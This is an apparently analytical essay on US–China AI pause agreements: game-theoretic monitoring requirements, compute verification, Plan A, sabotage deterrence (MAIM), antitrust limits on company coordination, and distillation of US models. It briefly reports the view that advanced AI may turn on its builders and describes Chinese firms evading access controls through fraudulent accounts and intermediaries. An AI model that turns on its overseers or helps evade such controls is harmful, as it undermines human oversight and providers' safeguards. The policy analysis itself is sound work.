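If both countries stop, neither falls behind, but either could get ahead by secretly starting again. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan works out when two self-interested governments would agree to a pause and keep to it. The answer depends heavily on how much time each would have to respond if the other broke the pause, and that time gets shorter as the pause goes on.

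### How much monitoring a pause needs

In Gan's game, each country puts these values on the possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Value to the country |
|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| It advances in secret and its rival doesn't respond | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It stays paused while its rival advances | 0.6 |

As before, survival is worth 1 and full control of the future another 4. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one develops AI and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. If both pause or both race, they share control equally, so each gets 1 + 2 = 3 if there is no catastrophe. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a race is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0.

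Without monitoring, a two-sided pause is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries race. The leader can propose some amount of monitoring, which the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, they race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then chooses whether to pause or to advance in secret. If inspectors catch a cheater within the response window, the other country restarts and both get a payoff of 1.0. If they don't, the cheater gets 3.2.

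If inspectors have a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as complying. If the chance is higher, a country does better to comply.

Let m be the average number of times a month that inspectors would detect a breakout in progress, and w the response window in months. The chance that they find nothing during the window is e^(−mw). Keeping it to 68% or less requires

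m ≥ 0.383 / w

The 0.383 is the natural logarithm of 2.2 / 1.5. It measures the temptation to cheat, since a successful breakout is worth 2.2 more than a race and a mutual pause is worth 1.5 more. With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032 per month, or about one detection every 31 months.

The countries also have to be willing to pay. Monitoring costs each of them 27m, and neither will spend more than the 1.5 it gains from avoiding a race, so

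m ≤ 1.5 / 27 ≈ 0.056

At the start of the pause, the amount needed is well below this limit. After subtracting about 0.86 for monitoring, each country still gets 1.64 from the pause, compared with 1.0 from a race.

This security is weak, though, because a breakout would still have a 68% chance of succeeding under the cheapest monitoring that deters cheating. The countries comply only because cheating wouldn't benefit them on average. A government that wanted to cut the chance of a successful breakout to 10% would need about 0.19 detections a month, at a cost of 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the pause. Monitoring also doesn't guarantee cooperation, because a country that expects its rival to race will race too.

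### Why the agreement has a clock

Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that breaks out later catches up sooner. In Gan's model, its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 after two years. The leader has to detect the breakout and restart within that time:

| Months into the pause | Response window, in months | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
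|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The countries can't agree on enough monitoring to deter cheating once the window is shorter than 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but the monitoring required would leave both countries worse off than racing.

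If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8. By then, so little of the planned 36-month pause would remain that the leader would restart on schedule before the follower could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would need a window of 13.8 months, so they could never agree. Slow responses matter too. If the leader took two months to restart after an alarm, the agreement would fail at month 10.9.

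These dates aren't forecasts of how long a treaty would last. Gan chose the values of survival and control without evidence, and the cost of monitoring is also illustrative. The dates also depend heavily on the assumed chance of catastrophe. With the takeoff model's 80% chance, a paused leader would at first fear a race too much to restart, so the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. With a 28% chance, avoiding a race is worth so little that the agreement fails almost at once. The more dependable result is that the window shrinks for as long as compute accumulates.

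The game also assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage by passing a paused leader. In the takeoff model, a follower that cheated from the first day of a 36-month pause would pass the leader, but the leader would still finish the takeoff first after restarting. Cheating would therefore be worth 3.2 only if the follower could exploit a temporary lead, for instance by using its AI to attack the leader's computer systems.

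Requiring safety research can also make an agreement last longer. If the follower matches the leader's safety work and inspectors confirm it, a mutual pause becomes safer while cheating becomes no more rewarding. Gan estimates that this would cut the risk under a mutual pause from 10% to 6.8% and sustain the agreement until month 25.5.

### What inspectors can find now

The game represents monitoring as a single number, but in practice inspectors would have to count chips, check what known data centres were doing and search for secret ones.

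New chips are the easiest to track. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could track each chip from a few factories to the data centre that installs it. Today, nobody could secretly build a factory capable of making frontier AI chips.

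Existing chips are harder to account for, because a government can leave some out of its declaration. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought AI chips into China with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute, and official sales records would not reliably show where those chips are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes checks on buyers, such as video inspections of data centres, which are fairly well established, and short-notice demands to return particular chips, which would be new.

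Inspectors could start visiting declared data centres now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that these visits need no new technology, but that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. It cites an assessment that the most demanding audits are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". These would combine surprise visits, destructive tests of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception.

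An inspector can't tell just by looking at a data centre's chips whether they are serving customers or training a better model. The operator could declare its jobs, and inspectors could rerun a random sample of them. If 1% of the declarations were false, a sample of 300 would miss all the false ones only about 5% of the time. But the operator could leave a training run off the list. To catch this, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes installing equipment at the data centre's connection to the outside world to make a timestamped digital fingerprint of everything going in and out. The operator would later have to show that its declared jobs accounted for all of that traffic. According to *Introducing Plan A*, equipment for this kind of monitoring would take one or two years to develop.

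Undeclared data centres are the biggest gap, and how well inspectors could find one depends on its size:

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power use | How visible it is |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Difficult to hide, even deliberately |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Satellites can usually spot its cooling equipment, unless the owner disguises it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Its cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel |
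| 100 | 0.1 MW | It fits in a 12-metre container |

Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. In its sample, it found every data centre above 10 MW and missed every one below. Electricity records are of limited help because a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill could also draw a steady 10 MW. Informants and intercepted messages could reveal smaller sites, although those sites employ fewer people who might talk. Outsiders don't know how much intelligence agencies can already detect.

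Some proposed treaties would require inspectors to find much smaller clusters. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, from MIRI, propose that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict AI training and dangerous research. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, monitoring under that treaty would begin at 16 H100s. Inspectors have almost no chance of finding 16 hidden chips, so they would have to track the chips before anyone hid them. Better algorithms will make the problem worse, because they reduce the compute needed to build a dangerous system.

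### Why hidden chips buy less than a full breakout

The 12-month window in Gan's game assumes the follower breaks out with its entire AI programme. If inspectors had accounted for nearly all of the follower's chips, a secret project would have far less compute. Suppose it had 1.5% of the follower's total, about the share that *Introducing Plan A* expects inspectors to miss. With Gan's diminishing returns, its research would run at about 12% of the usual speed. In the earlier 30-point example, it would need about 26 months to catch up instead of 12, even if it copied the leader as quickly as before.

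If inspectors also tracked every new chip, the hidden project couldn't add compute. The response window would then shrink only as algorithms improved, no longer because compute kept doubling. This is a strong reason to put chip counting ahead of more elaborate checks.

A country could still expel the inspectors and use everything it had built. But its rival would know immediately and, even after a two-year pause, would have more than five months to restart. The country that withdrew would then get a race, worth 1.0 in the game, instead of a pause worth 2.5. It would have reason to withdraw only if it had become much more optimistic about its chances in a race, or if its rival was unwilling to restart.

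### What inspections give away

Verification looks cheap. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and verification would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. The bigger drawback may be that verification exposes secrets, which Gan's game does not include.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) explains why it is hard to verify a pause without exposing sensitive information. The same data centre may serve customers, analyse intelligence and support military programmes. An inspector who learns enough to rule out a banned training run may also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its compute and where its bottlenecks are. Future AI systems could make this worse by helping a rival extract more from records it has already collected.

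A government that fears spying will limit access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the treaty can then use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections. Something similar happened in 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two governments discussed on-site inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven, though neither number came from a technical calculation. They also disagreed about how the inspections would work, and the final treaty left out underground tests, the kind that most needed inspecting.

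Daley recommends designing equipment that reveals whether a country is complying and as little else as possible, and letting the inspected country check what information leaves. Nobody has shown that this would work against a determined government. Inspections also have to be fast enough to uncover a training run before the cheater has finished and copied the model.

### How Plan A would work

Plan A, which *AI 2040* recommends, is a detailed attempt to meet these requirements. Under the plan, the United States and China make a deal in 2029. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, both countries declare their compute and stop all new training while they negotiate the rest. They take joint control of the supply of new chips and move existing ones to data centres that both sides can audit. Companies then resume training under a shared, rising limit and publish their research methods. In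 2035 the two countries pause AI development at the level of top human experts, and in 2040 they restart it.

That five-year pause is far longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's example, and *Introducing Plan A* gives reasons not to extend it further. Arms-control agreements tend to break down. START and its successor, New START, limited American and Soviet (later Russian) nuclear weapons for a few decades, but Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A longer pause also gives a secret project more time, and better chips and algorithms might eventually let someone build dangerous AI with equipment that a university could afford.

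Plan A's main answer to a breakout is that a secret project would be too slow. According to a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, such a project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading companies had before the deal. The AI Futures Project gives it less than a 10% chance of staying hidden and moving fast enough to win, and concludes that China wouldn't find it worthwhile. A reader objected that China might gain anyway, because the deal would slow the United States even if the secret project failed. That is a good objection if nothing happens to a cheater who gets caught, but in Gan's game, losing the pause is the penalty that deters cheating.

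The odds are also uncertain. *Additional Research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects. Open research makes the odds harder to estimate because it helps each side see what the other is doing but would also give new algorithms to anyone working in secret.

The research group Forethought raises a different problem in *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, which is that the later the deal collapses, the faster the takeoff could be. Compute in the scenario grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. By the AI Futures Project's own estimate, every tenfold increase makes a takeoff about five times as fast. A takeoff that would have lasted a year could therefore take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

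Kokotajlo's remedy, according to Rodriguez and Cox, is to destroy the data centres built since the deal if the deal breaks down. Mowshowitz calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". The threat would make breaking the deal much less attractive, but it is hard to believe governments would carry it out. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037, so a country that destroyed most of its AI would lose most of its workforce. It would also have to trust that its rival was doing the same.

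Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can show whether a country is breaking the rules but can't give it a reason to keep accepting them as technology and relative power change. He also argues that the scheme still requires each side to trust the equipment, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes. These are fair criticisms, though a treaty doesn't need complete trust if cheating is unlikely to benefit either side. *AI 2040* itself gives something like Plan A a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

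### Could the threat of sabotage replace inspections?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, describe a harsher way to enforce restraint, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a country that tried to dominate the world through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. The methods include espionage, cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Former Google CEO suggests building data centers in remote locations*. To keep a conflict under control, the paper recommends building data centres far from cities, letting rivals see into them and making clear in advance how each side would escalate.

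If a rival broke the pause, the leader could sabotage the rival's data centres, which would slow the dangerous project without starting another. Restarting its own development would instead create a race, which the leader may fear more than losing. The threat of sabotage, if it were credible, could therefore protect a pause during the early months, when a threat to restart would not be credible in Gan's model.

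*To MAIM or Not to MAIM*, a LessWrong post, calls MAIM the best attempt so far at an international deterrence framework for AI, but argues that it begins to break down under scrutiny, especially when compared with nuclear deterrence. Under nuclear deterrence, a country threatens to retaliate after an attack, which is usually obvious. Under MAIM, it has to strike first, based on evidence that its rival is getting close to something nobody has built before. It therefore risks starting a conflict over a false alarm or, if it waits for certainty, acting too late.

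A strike on a data centre might also fail to stop the project, because the model may have copies elsewhere and the researchers will still know how to build it. The country under attack might retaliate with conventional or even nuclear weapons, which is why the AI Futures Project ranks Plan B, its own sabotage scenario, well below an agreement. Sabotage still depends on monitoring, since a country can't disable a data centre it hasn't found.

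### Would it help if the two sides were level?

A leader that pauses until its rival catches up might hope that two equal powers could make a deal more easily. This hope has some basis, because neither could expect an easy victory and both would gain a lot from a truce. Daley thinks two countries are most likely to accept mutual monitoring when neither can be sure that a temporary lead will last. A country that expects its lead to become permanent has little reason to give its rival any warning.

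Gan's game partly supports this. In the basic example, each country would get half the control over the future if they raced. If the leader would get 60% instead, the follower has less to gain from avoiding a race by sharing control, and so more reason to cheat. The agreement then fails at month 2.9 instead of month 18.9. If two countries have equally long response windows, an agreement is easiest when they also have equal prospects in a race.

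But being closer also shortens the response windows. These followers are all six months behind, and differ in how much research they do for themselves:

| Follower's own research, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time at the start | When the agreement fails |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 12.0 months | Month 18.9 |
| 27% | 9.1 months | Month 8.0 |
| 42% | 7.6 months | Month 2.5 |
| 100%, with equal compute and no copying | 4.4 months | It never begins |

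The last follower would catch up about 2.7 times as fast as the first, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Earlier estimates of China's compute suggested that its own research might run at 27% to 42% of the American pace. On those figures, an agreement at the basic monitoring cost would last only a few months. If monitoring cost half as much, the countries would need a window of only 3.45 months, so even the follower with equal compute could take part.

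When the two countries have equally good AI, either one takes the lead as soon as it cheats. If any lead is decisive, no amount of monitoring will deter cheating. Parity is much safer if small leads don't matter, so Gan asks how large a lead a cheater would need, measured in months of full-speed progress. If a six-month lead is decisive, the countries can't reach an agreement at the basic monitoring cost. If a cheater needs 12 months, an agreement can last until month 12.4, and if it needs 18, until month 22.8.

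A leader that gives up its advantage before negotiating also loses bargaining power. *Introducing Plan A* suggests that China might accept a deal partly because it is losing, so an enforced tie would improve its position. While the United States is ahead, it can offer that tie in return for thorough inspections. Once China has caught up, it already has the tie. Both countries would still fear catastrophe, but the United States would have less to offer in return for inspections, which are especially necessary in an agreement between equals. It makes more sense for a leader that wants a coordinated pause to negotiate while it is ahead than to hope that parity will produce a deal.

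### What parity did in the Cold War

Parity helped the United States and the Soviet Union limit their nuclear weapons because each could destroy the other. Daley notes that some of their agreements rested partly on accepting this mutual vulnerability. Once both sides had thousands of warheads, a few hidden missiles would not have let either win a war, so inspectors could miss some cheating without disaster. A country that discovered cheating would also have had time to respond. In a 1989 assessment of START cited by Gan, American officials treated whether they could counter violations in time as a separate question from whether they could detect them.

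AI may not offer the same margin for error. A small secret lead could grow quickly during a takeoff, and a country that finished first might be able to disable its rival's programme. Missile silos are also easier to monitor than data centres, because they stay in one place and have no civilian use.

In one respect, though, AI gives rivals a stronger reason for restraint than nuclear weapons do. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo points out that nuclear weapons are unlikely to go off by accident and kill their owners. He thinks that under current conditions, advanced AI would more likely than not turn on the people who built it. A country that believed this would want limits on its own AI as well as its rival's, whether or not one was ahead. As an example of rivals working together, he cites the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials stayed in constant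 contact to plan the war even as Soviet spies were trying to steal atomic bomb secrets.

The Cold War may not be an appealing model in Beijing. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) describes an exchange with a Chinese counterpart, who was told that nuclear coordination had taken more than a decade to build after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

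The technical work also took a long time. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley wants governments, companies and independent scientists to start testing ways to monitor AI now, in much shorter cycles and before negotiating positions harden. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also argues that early research could make a later agreement easier by reducing its cost and the security concerns. In Gan's game, halving the cost of monitoring makes the agreement last about a year longer, and between near equals it can determine whether they reach one at all.

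## What do models with two blocs leave out?

Gan's game of inspection and cheating has two players, as do most of the models so far. A model like this assumes that:

1. one decision-maker on each side controls everything that side does;
2. a single scale measures how capable each side's AI is;
3. both sides want the same prize;
4. there is a finish line, and whoever crosses it first wins;
5. nobody else matters.

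Dropping any of these five simplifications could strengthen or weaken the case for a pause, depending on which one is dropped. Much also depends on whether a company or a government would pause.

### The competitor at home

An American company can be months ahead of China but only weeks ahead of another American company. GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's capability index for about a year after its release in March 2023. No later model had led for as long by July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, Google DeepMind took first place from OpenAI on 31 March 2025 and held it only until 16 April. Chinese models, by contrast, have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months.

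Other evidence also suggests that several labs are close together. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that in March 2026 the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI scored between 1,481 and 1,503 in the Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. By the usual formula for such ratings, the top model would win about 53% of votes against the fourth. But it would win only about 58% against Alibaba's, so the Arena may be too blunt to show much of a gap between any of the labs. Also in March 2026, Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, counted "at least five frontier AI labs" and welcomed how they kept leapfrogging each other, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026).

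These comparisons cover released models, and a company's lead may be longer if unreleased models are counted. But suppose the leading American company is six months ahead of China and two months ahead of its nearest American competitor. If it pauses, the competitor, which has similar compute and does its own research, catches up in about two months and then continues to advance the American frontier. The pause delays the frontier by two months at most, so the company cannot use the other four months of the country's lead by pausing alone.

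This counts against a pause by one company and in favor of a rule that binds every company in the country, because the national lead sets the limit on a pause only under such a rule. Many people in the industry seem to agree. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the labs wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that would hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted Leo Gao of OpenAI: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

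### Why competitors may need permission to stop together

Companies that agree to slow down could break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements between competitors to limit output. As Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, a joint pause is, on its face, an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

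The legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend than a formal agreement among the companies, although one company's failed test still holds back another company's product. A formal agreement carries the most legal risk. The commitments, inspections and penalties that would make a pause hold are also what a plaintiff would use to prove that an agreement existed.

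Pleading safety might not help. When an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, the Supreme Court called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic if the risk were catastrophic, but a company could find out only by going through years of litigation and risking triple damages.

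Amodei wrote in September 2026 that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. Two days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company wouldn't wait for one, and the next day its policy chief said OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September four consumers sued those three companies and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They present Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating.

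An antitrust exemption has powerful opponents. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption, since the two together could protect them from new competitors. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reported that he was giving a personal opinion. By October, however, the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable, because a joint slowdown would spare the companies much expensive competition whether or not it made anyone safer.

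A bill introduced in July is meant to separate the two. It would protect companies that coordinate delays in developing or releasing AI to address listed risks, such as a substantial loss of the ability to oversee AI or shut it down. The companies would have to notify the Department of Justice first and, if sued, prove that they had acted in good faith and for no other purpose. The department could still ask a court to stop them. This account comes from Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, written by supporters of the bill who advised its sponsors. The article also reports that fear of competition law has kept members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, from even discussing how to stop Chinese companies from distilling their models. Senators also tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to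 add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

Evan Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that even without a new law, companies can do more safety work together than the debate over a waiver suggests. But sharing test results is very different from agreeing to stop development together. Felstead's cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop when their models cross specified thresholds, since obeying a law isn't a conspiracy, but he considers this the least likely option in the near term. Competition law is therefore a serious obstacle to a pause that companies arrange among themselves, but only a minor one if the government orders it.

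### National totals and single projects

A country's total compute also says little about what one company can do with its share. The AI Futures Project's estimates of who had the world's advanced AI chips in 2024, and of how they might be concentrated later, give very different ratios depending on which projects one compares. The last column uses Gan's assumption that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research:

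| Leader and follower | Shares of world compute | Ratio | Follower's research speed, relative to the leader's |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 75% and 15% | 5 to 1 | 45% |
| Google and DeepSeek | 15% and 1% | 15 to 1 | 26% |
| Largest American company and a Chinese national project | 15–20% and 10% | 1.5–2 to 1 | 71–82% |

These figures are rough, partly because Google doesn't use all its chips for AI, but they show how much national totals can mislead in both directions. While China's chips are spread across companies, its total overstates how fast any single Chinese company is, so the leader can pause for longer than the totals suggest. If China pooled its chips and American companies stayed separate, the totals would understate how close the contest had become.

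Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* finds no concerted effort so far by the Chinese government to centralise compute, though a long American pause might prompt one.

### A lead in what?

Two-bloc models usually give each side a single capability score. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) objects that a country can lead in cyber offence, robotics, manufacturing or the use of AI in institutions without leading in the others. China might have AI in more factories and hospitals while an American company has the best model for mathematics. Bauschard also argues that an advantage matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other.

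In *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, Klaassen and McDonald (2026) think China may already be years ahead in deployment. They note that it uses more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined. This suggests that China could turn a given model into physical output more quickly, but it doesn't show that China gets more out of the best AI, because many of those robots have little to do with frontier models.

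Being overtaken on a general test would matter less to a leader that pauses than the models imply, since a small advantage in score may have no military use. But people keep using existing systems during a pause, and a follower that uses them better could gain economic and military strength while the capability gap stayed the same. A leader worried about cyberattacks or drones should estimate the catch-up time for those capabilities, which may be longer or shorter than for AI in general.

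### Do both sides want the same prize?

Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers treat AI as a general-purpose technology and want it in manufacturing, healthcare, education and government. In Chan's account, this goal differs from the race many Americans describe, in which the first country to reach AGI gains lasting dominance. China's national plan for spreading AI through these sectors, the AI Plus initiative, doesn't mention AGI, according to Transformer. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity.

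Some evidence suggests that China does want AGI. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about building it, and China's latest Five-Year Plan says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", though Transformer interprets this wording as cautious. Chan himself compares China's drive to make its own chips to the Manhattan Project, and the plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to get past American export controls. But the chip drive is weak evidence, because a government would need chips whether it wanted AGI or just AI in every factory.

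Spending is more informative. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. A country racing for AGI would probably try to concentrate its money and compute, and China hasn't. But Chan says China's focus on efficiency and adoption comes partly from its shortage of chips and capital. If the shortage eased, its priorities might change. There is fairly good evidence that Beijing isn't making an all-out attempt at AGI now, but much weaker evidence about what it would do if it saw a chance of getting there first.

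Washington doesn't have a single goal either. Transformer quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack".

If China mainly wants adoption, the leader can pause more safely, because its rival is doing less frontier research. China would also give up less under an agreement, since it could keep spreading existing AI through its economy during a pause. But a government that thinks of AI as a technology like electricity may see no catastrophe to avoid. Klaassen and McDonald cite a survey in which students at elite Chinese universities ranked misaligned AI last among existential risks, behind nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Students don't make policy, but a government with the same view would have little reason to accept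 inspectors.

### Is there a finish line?

Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that countries are not in an AI race. The space race ended when someone reached the Moon, but military AI has no such endpoint because its capabilities keep accumulating. Other countries quickly copy each advance, so a country that speeds up also speeds up its rivals. In the civilian market, AI has few of the network effects that lock customers in to the first successful product. Arbel and Tokson think a country could win permanently only by using a temporary advantage to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research or threaten it into permanent submission.

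Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improving AI would give one developer a permanent lead. A system that could build its own successor might improve very quickly, but they argue that a lasting advantage would require exponential growth, and they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent it. They think competitors would catch up soon after their own systems began to improve themselves.

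How large an advantage a six-month lead gives depends on how fast AI improves. If capability doubles every six months, the leader's AI is always twice as capable as the follower's. If it doubles every month, the leader's is 64 times as capable. By September 2026, Amodei was reporting a drastic speed-up because AI was helping to build its successors. Nobody knows how far that will go, but it makes a large temporary advantage more plausible than it looked when Arbel and Tokson wrote in May.

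Even a brief advantage of this kind could be enough if the leader could use it to do something irreversible. Arbel and Tokson doubt that even very advanced AI could disable China's nuclear deterrent, since many of its nuclear systems are not connected to networks. If they are right, a country could be far ahead for six months and still be unable to end the contest. Bauschard adds that trying to get that far ahead might start a war, because Chinese leaders who saw an overwhelming American lead coming could decide to act against Taiwan while they still had the chance.

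Without a finish line, a leader loses less by letting its rival catch up, and a mutual pause becomes better than racing alone at a lower risk of catastrophe. If catastrophe is 5 points worse than a mutual pause, the earlier formula, W / (W + D), puts that threshold at 50% when winning is 5 points better than the pause, and at 17% when winning is only 1 point better.

But a unilateral pause also achieves less if finishing first doesn't end the danger from the other side's AI. In Gan's model, this assumption raises the risk after a 12-month pause by the leader from 29% to 94%. Someone who agrees with Arbel and Tokson should therefore be more interested in an agreement, or in sharing safety research, than in a pause that uses up the leader's lead. Arbel and Tokson favour measured pacing, common safety standards and international agreements on military AI.

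### If both blocs stopped

The AI Futures Project estimated that countries other than the United States and China had about 10% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024. That is at least as much as OpenAI had and about ten times as much as DeepSeek, but it is spread across many countries. Some of them might keep developing AI during a pause, including France, which has its own AI developer, Mistral, and the United Arab Emirates, which is building large data centres.

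Third countries could start from open-weight models, the best of which were about four months behind the frontier in early 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate. If both blocs stopped, a third country with 1% of the world's compute, about what DeepSeek had, could try to close that gap with its own research. With Gan's diminishing returns to compute, it would do research at about 26% of the speed of a company with 15% of the world's compute, and would need about 15 months to catch up. If all the third countries pooled their chips, they would need about five months. These figures assume that nobody copies the leading closed models or adds chips, either of which would shorten the time.

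The two blocs could therefore ignore third countries during a pause of a few months, but not during one of several years. A halt of a decade or more, which some people want, would have to include those countries or cut off their supply of chips. Cutting off new chips is realistic because nearly all advanced chips depend on TSMC and ASML. The two blocs would need help from Taiwan and the Netherlands, where those companies are based.

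### The case for keeping it simple

The best defence of two-bloc models is that two states have about 90% of the compute and could bind their own companies. If both governments ordered a pause, the gaps of a few weeks between American companies would no longer matter, and companies that obeyed would face little risk under competition law. The remaining contest would be between two governments, much as in the models.

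Anthropic describes Chinese labs as being under the jurisdiction and control of the Communist Party. The American government has less control over American AI companies, but it has already restricted what they do with their models. In 2026, according to Just Security, the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days, and OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Those measures limited who could use finished models, but a pause would have to stop companies from training new ones.

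## How do companies that work across borders weaken a pause?

The American and Chinese governments could each order their own companies to stop developing AI, but those companies work across borders. American developers hire Chinese researchers, Chinese developers train models on American chips in Southeast Asia, and each side studies the other's products. Critics of a pause conclude that a country can't stop AI development by halting its own companies' work.

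This objection combines three effects, one of which favors a pause. Leaks shorten the lead that the leader could use for a pause, and companies can move development to places that haven't paused. But a pause also cuts off the supply of new work to leak, which slows a follower that relies on it.

### Papers, products and open models

Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Arbel and Tokson recount how OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. Secrecy offers only limited protection. OpenAI revealed little about how it had built o1, its first reasoning model, which came out in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way. Arbel and Tokson think competitors learned the key fact from the release of o1 itself: letting a model reason at length before answering works at scale. Competitors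 then knew where to put their effort. OpenAI could have prevented this only by keeping the product private.

Companies give away more when they release open-weight models, because anyone can keep and modify them. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Meta's Llama models, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out DeepSeek's techniques. Nearly all the leading open-weight models are now Chinese, so open-weight releases help third countries more than they help China catch up.

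### Distillation

Distillation gives a company some of a rival model's abilities without the cost of the research behind them. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a think-tank report from October 2026, gives Anthropic's figures for four Chinese companies, which total at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic attributes more than 28.8 million of these to operators linked to Alibaba, who used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day but only about 26 per account, so each account could have passed for a busy customer.

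American companies don't offer these models in China, so the Chinese companies reach them through intermediaries called transfer stations, which hide where a request comes from. The Chinese companies also act quickly when a new model comes out. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day.

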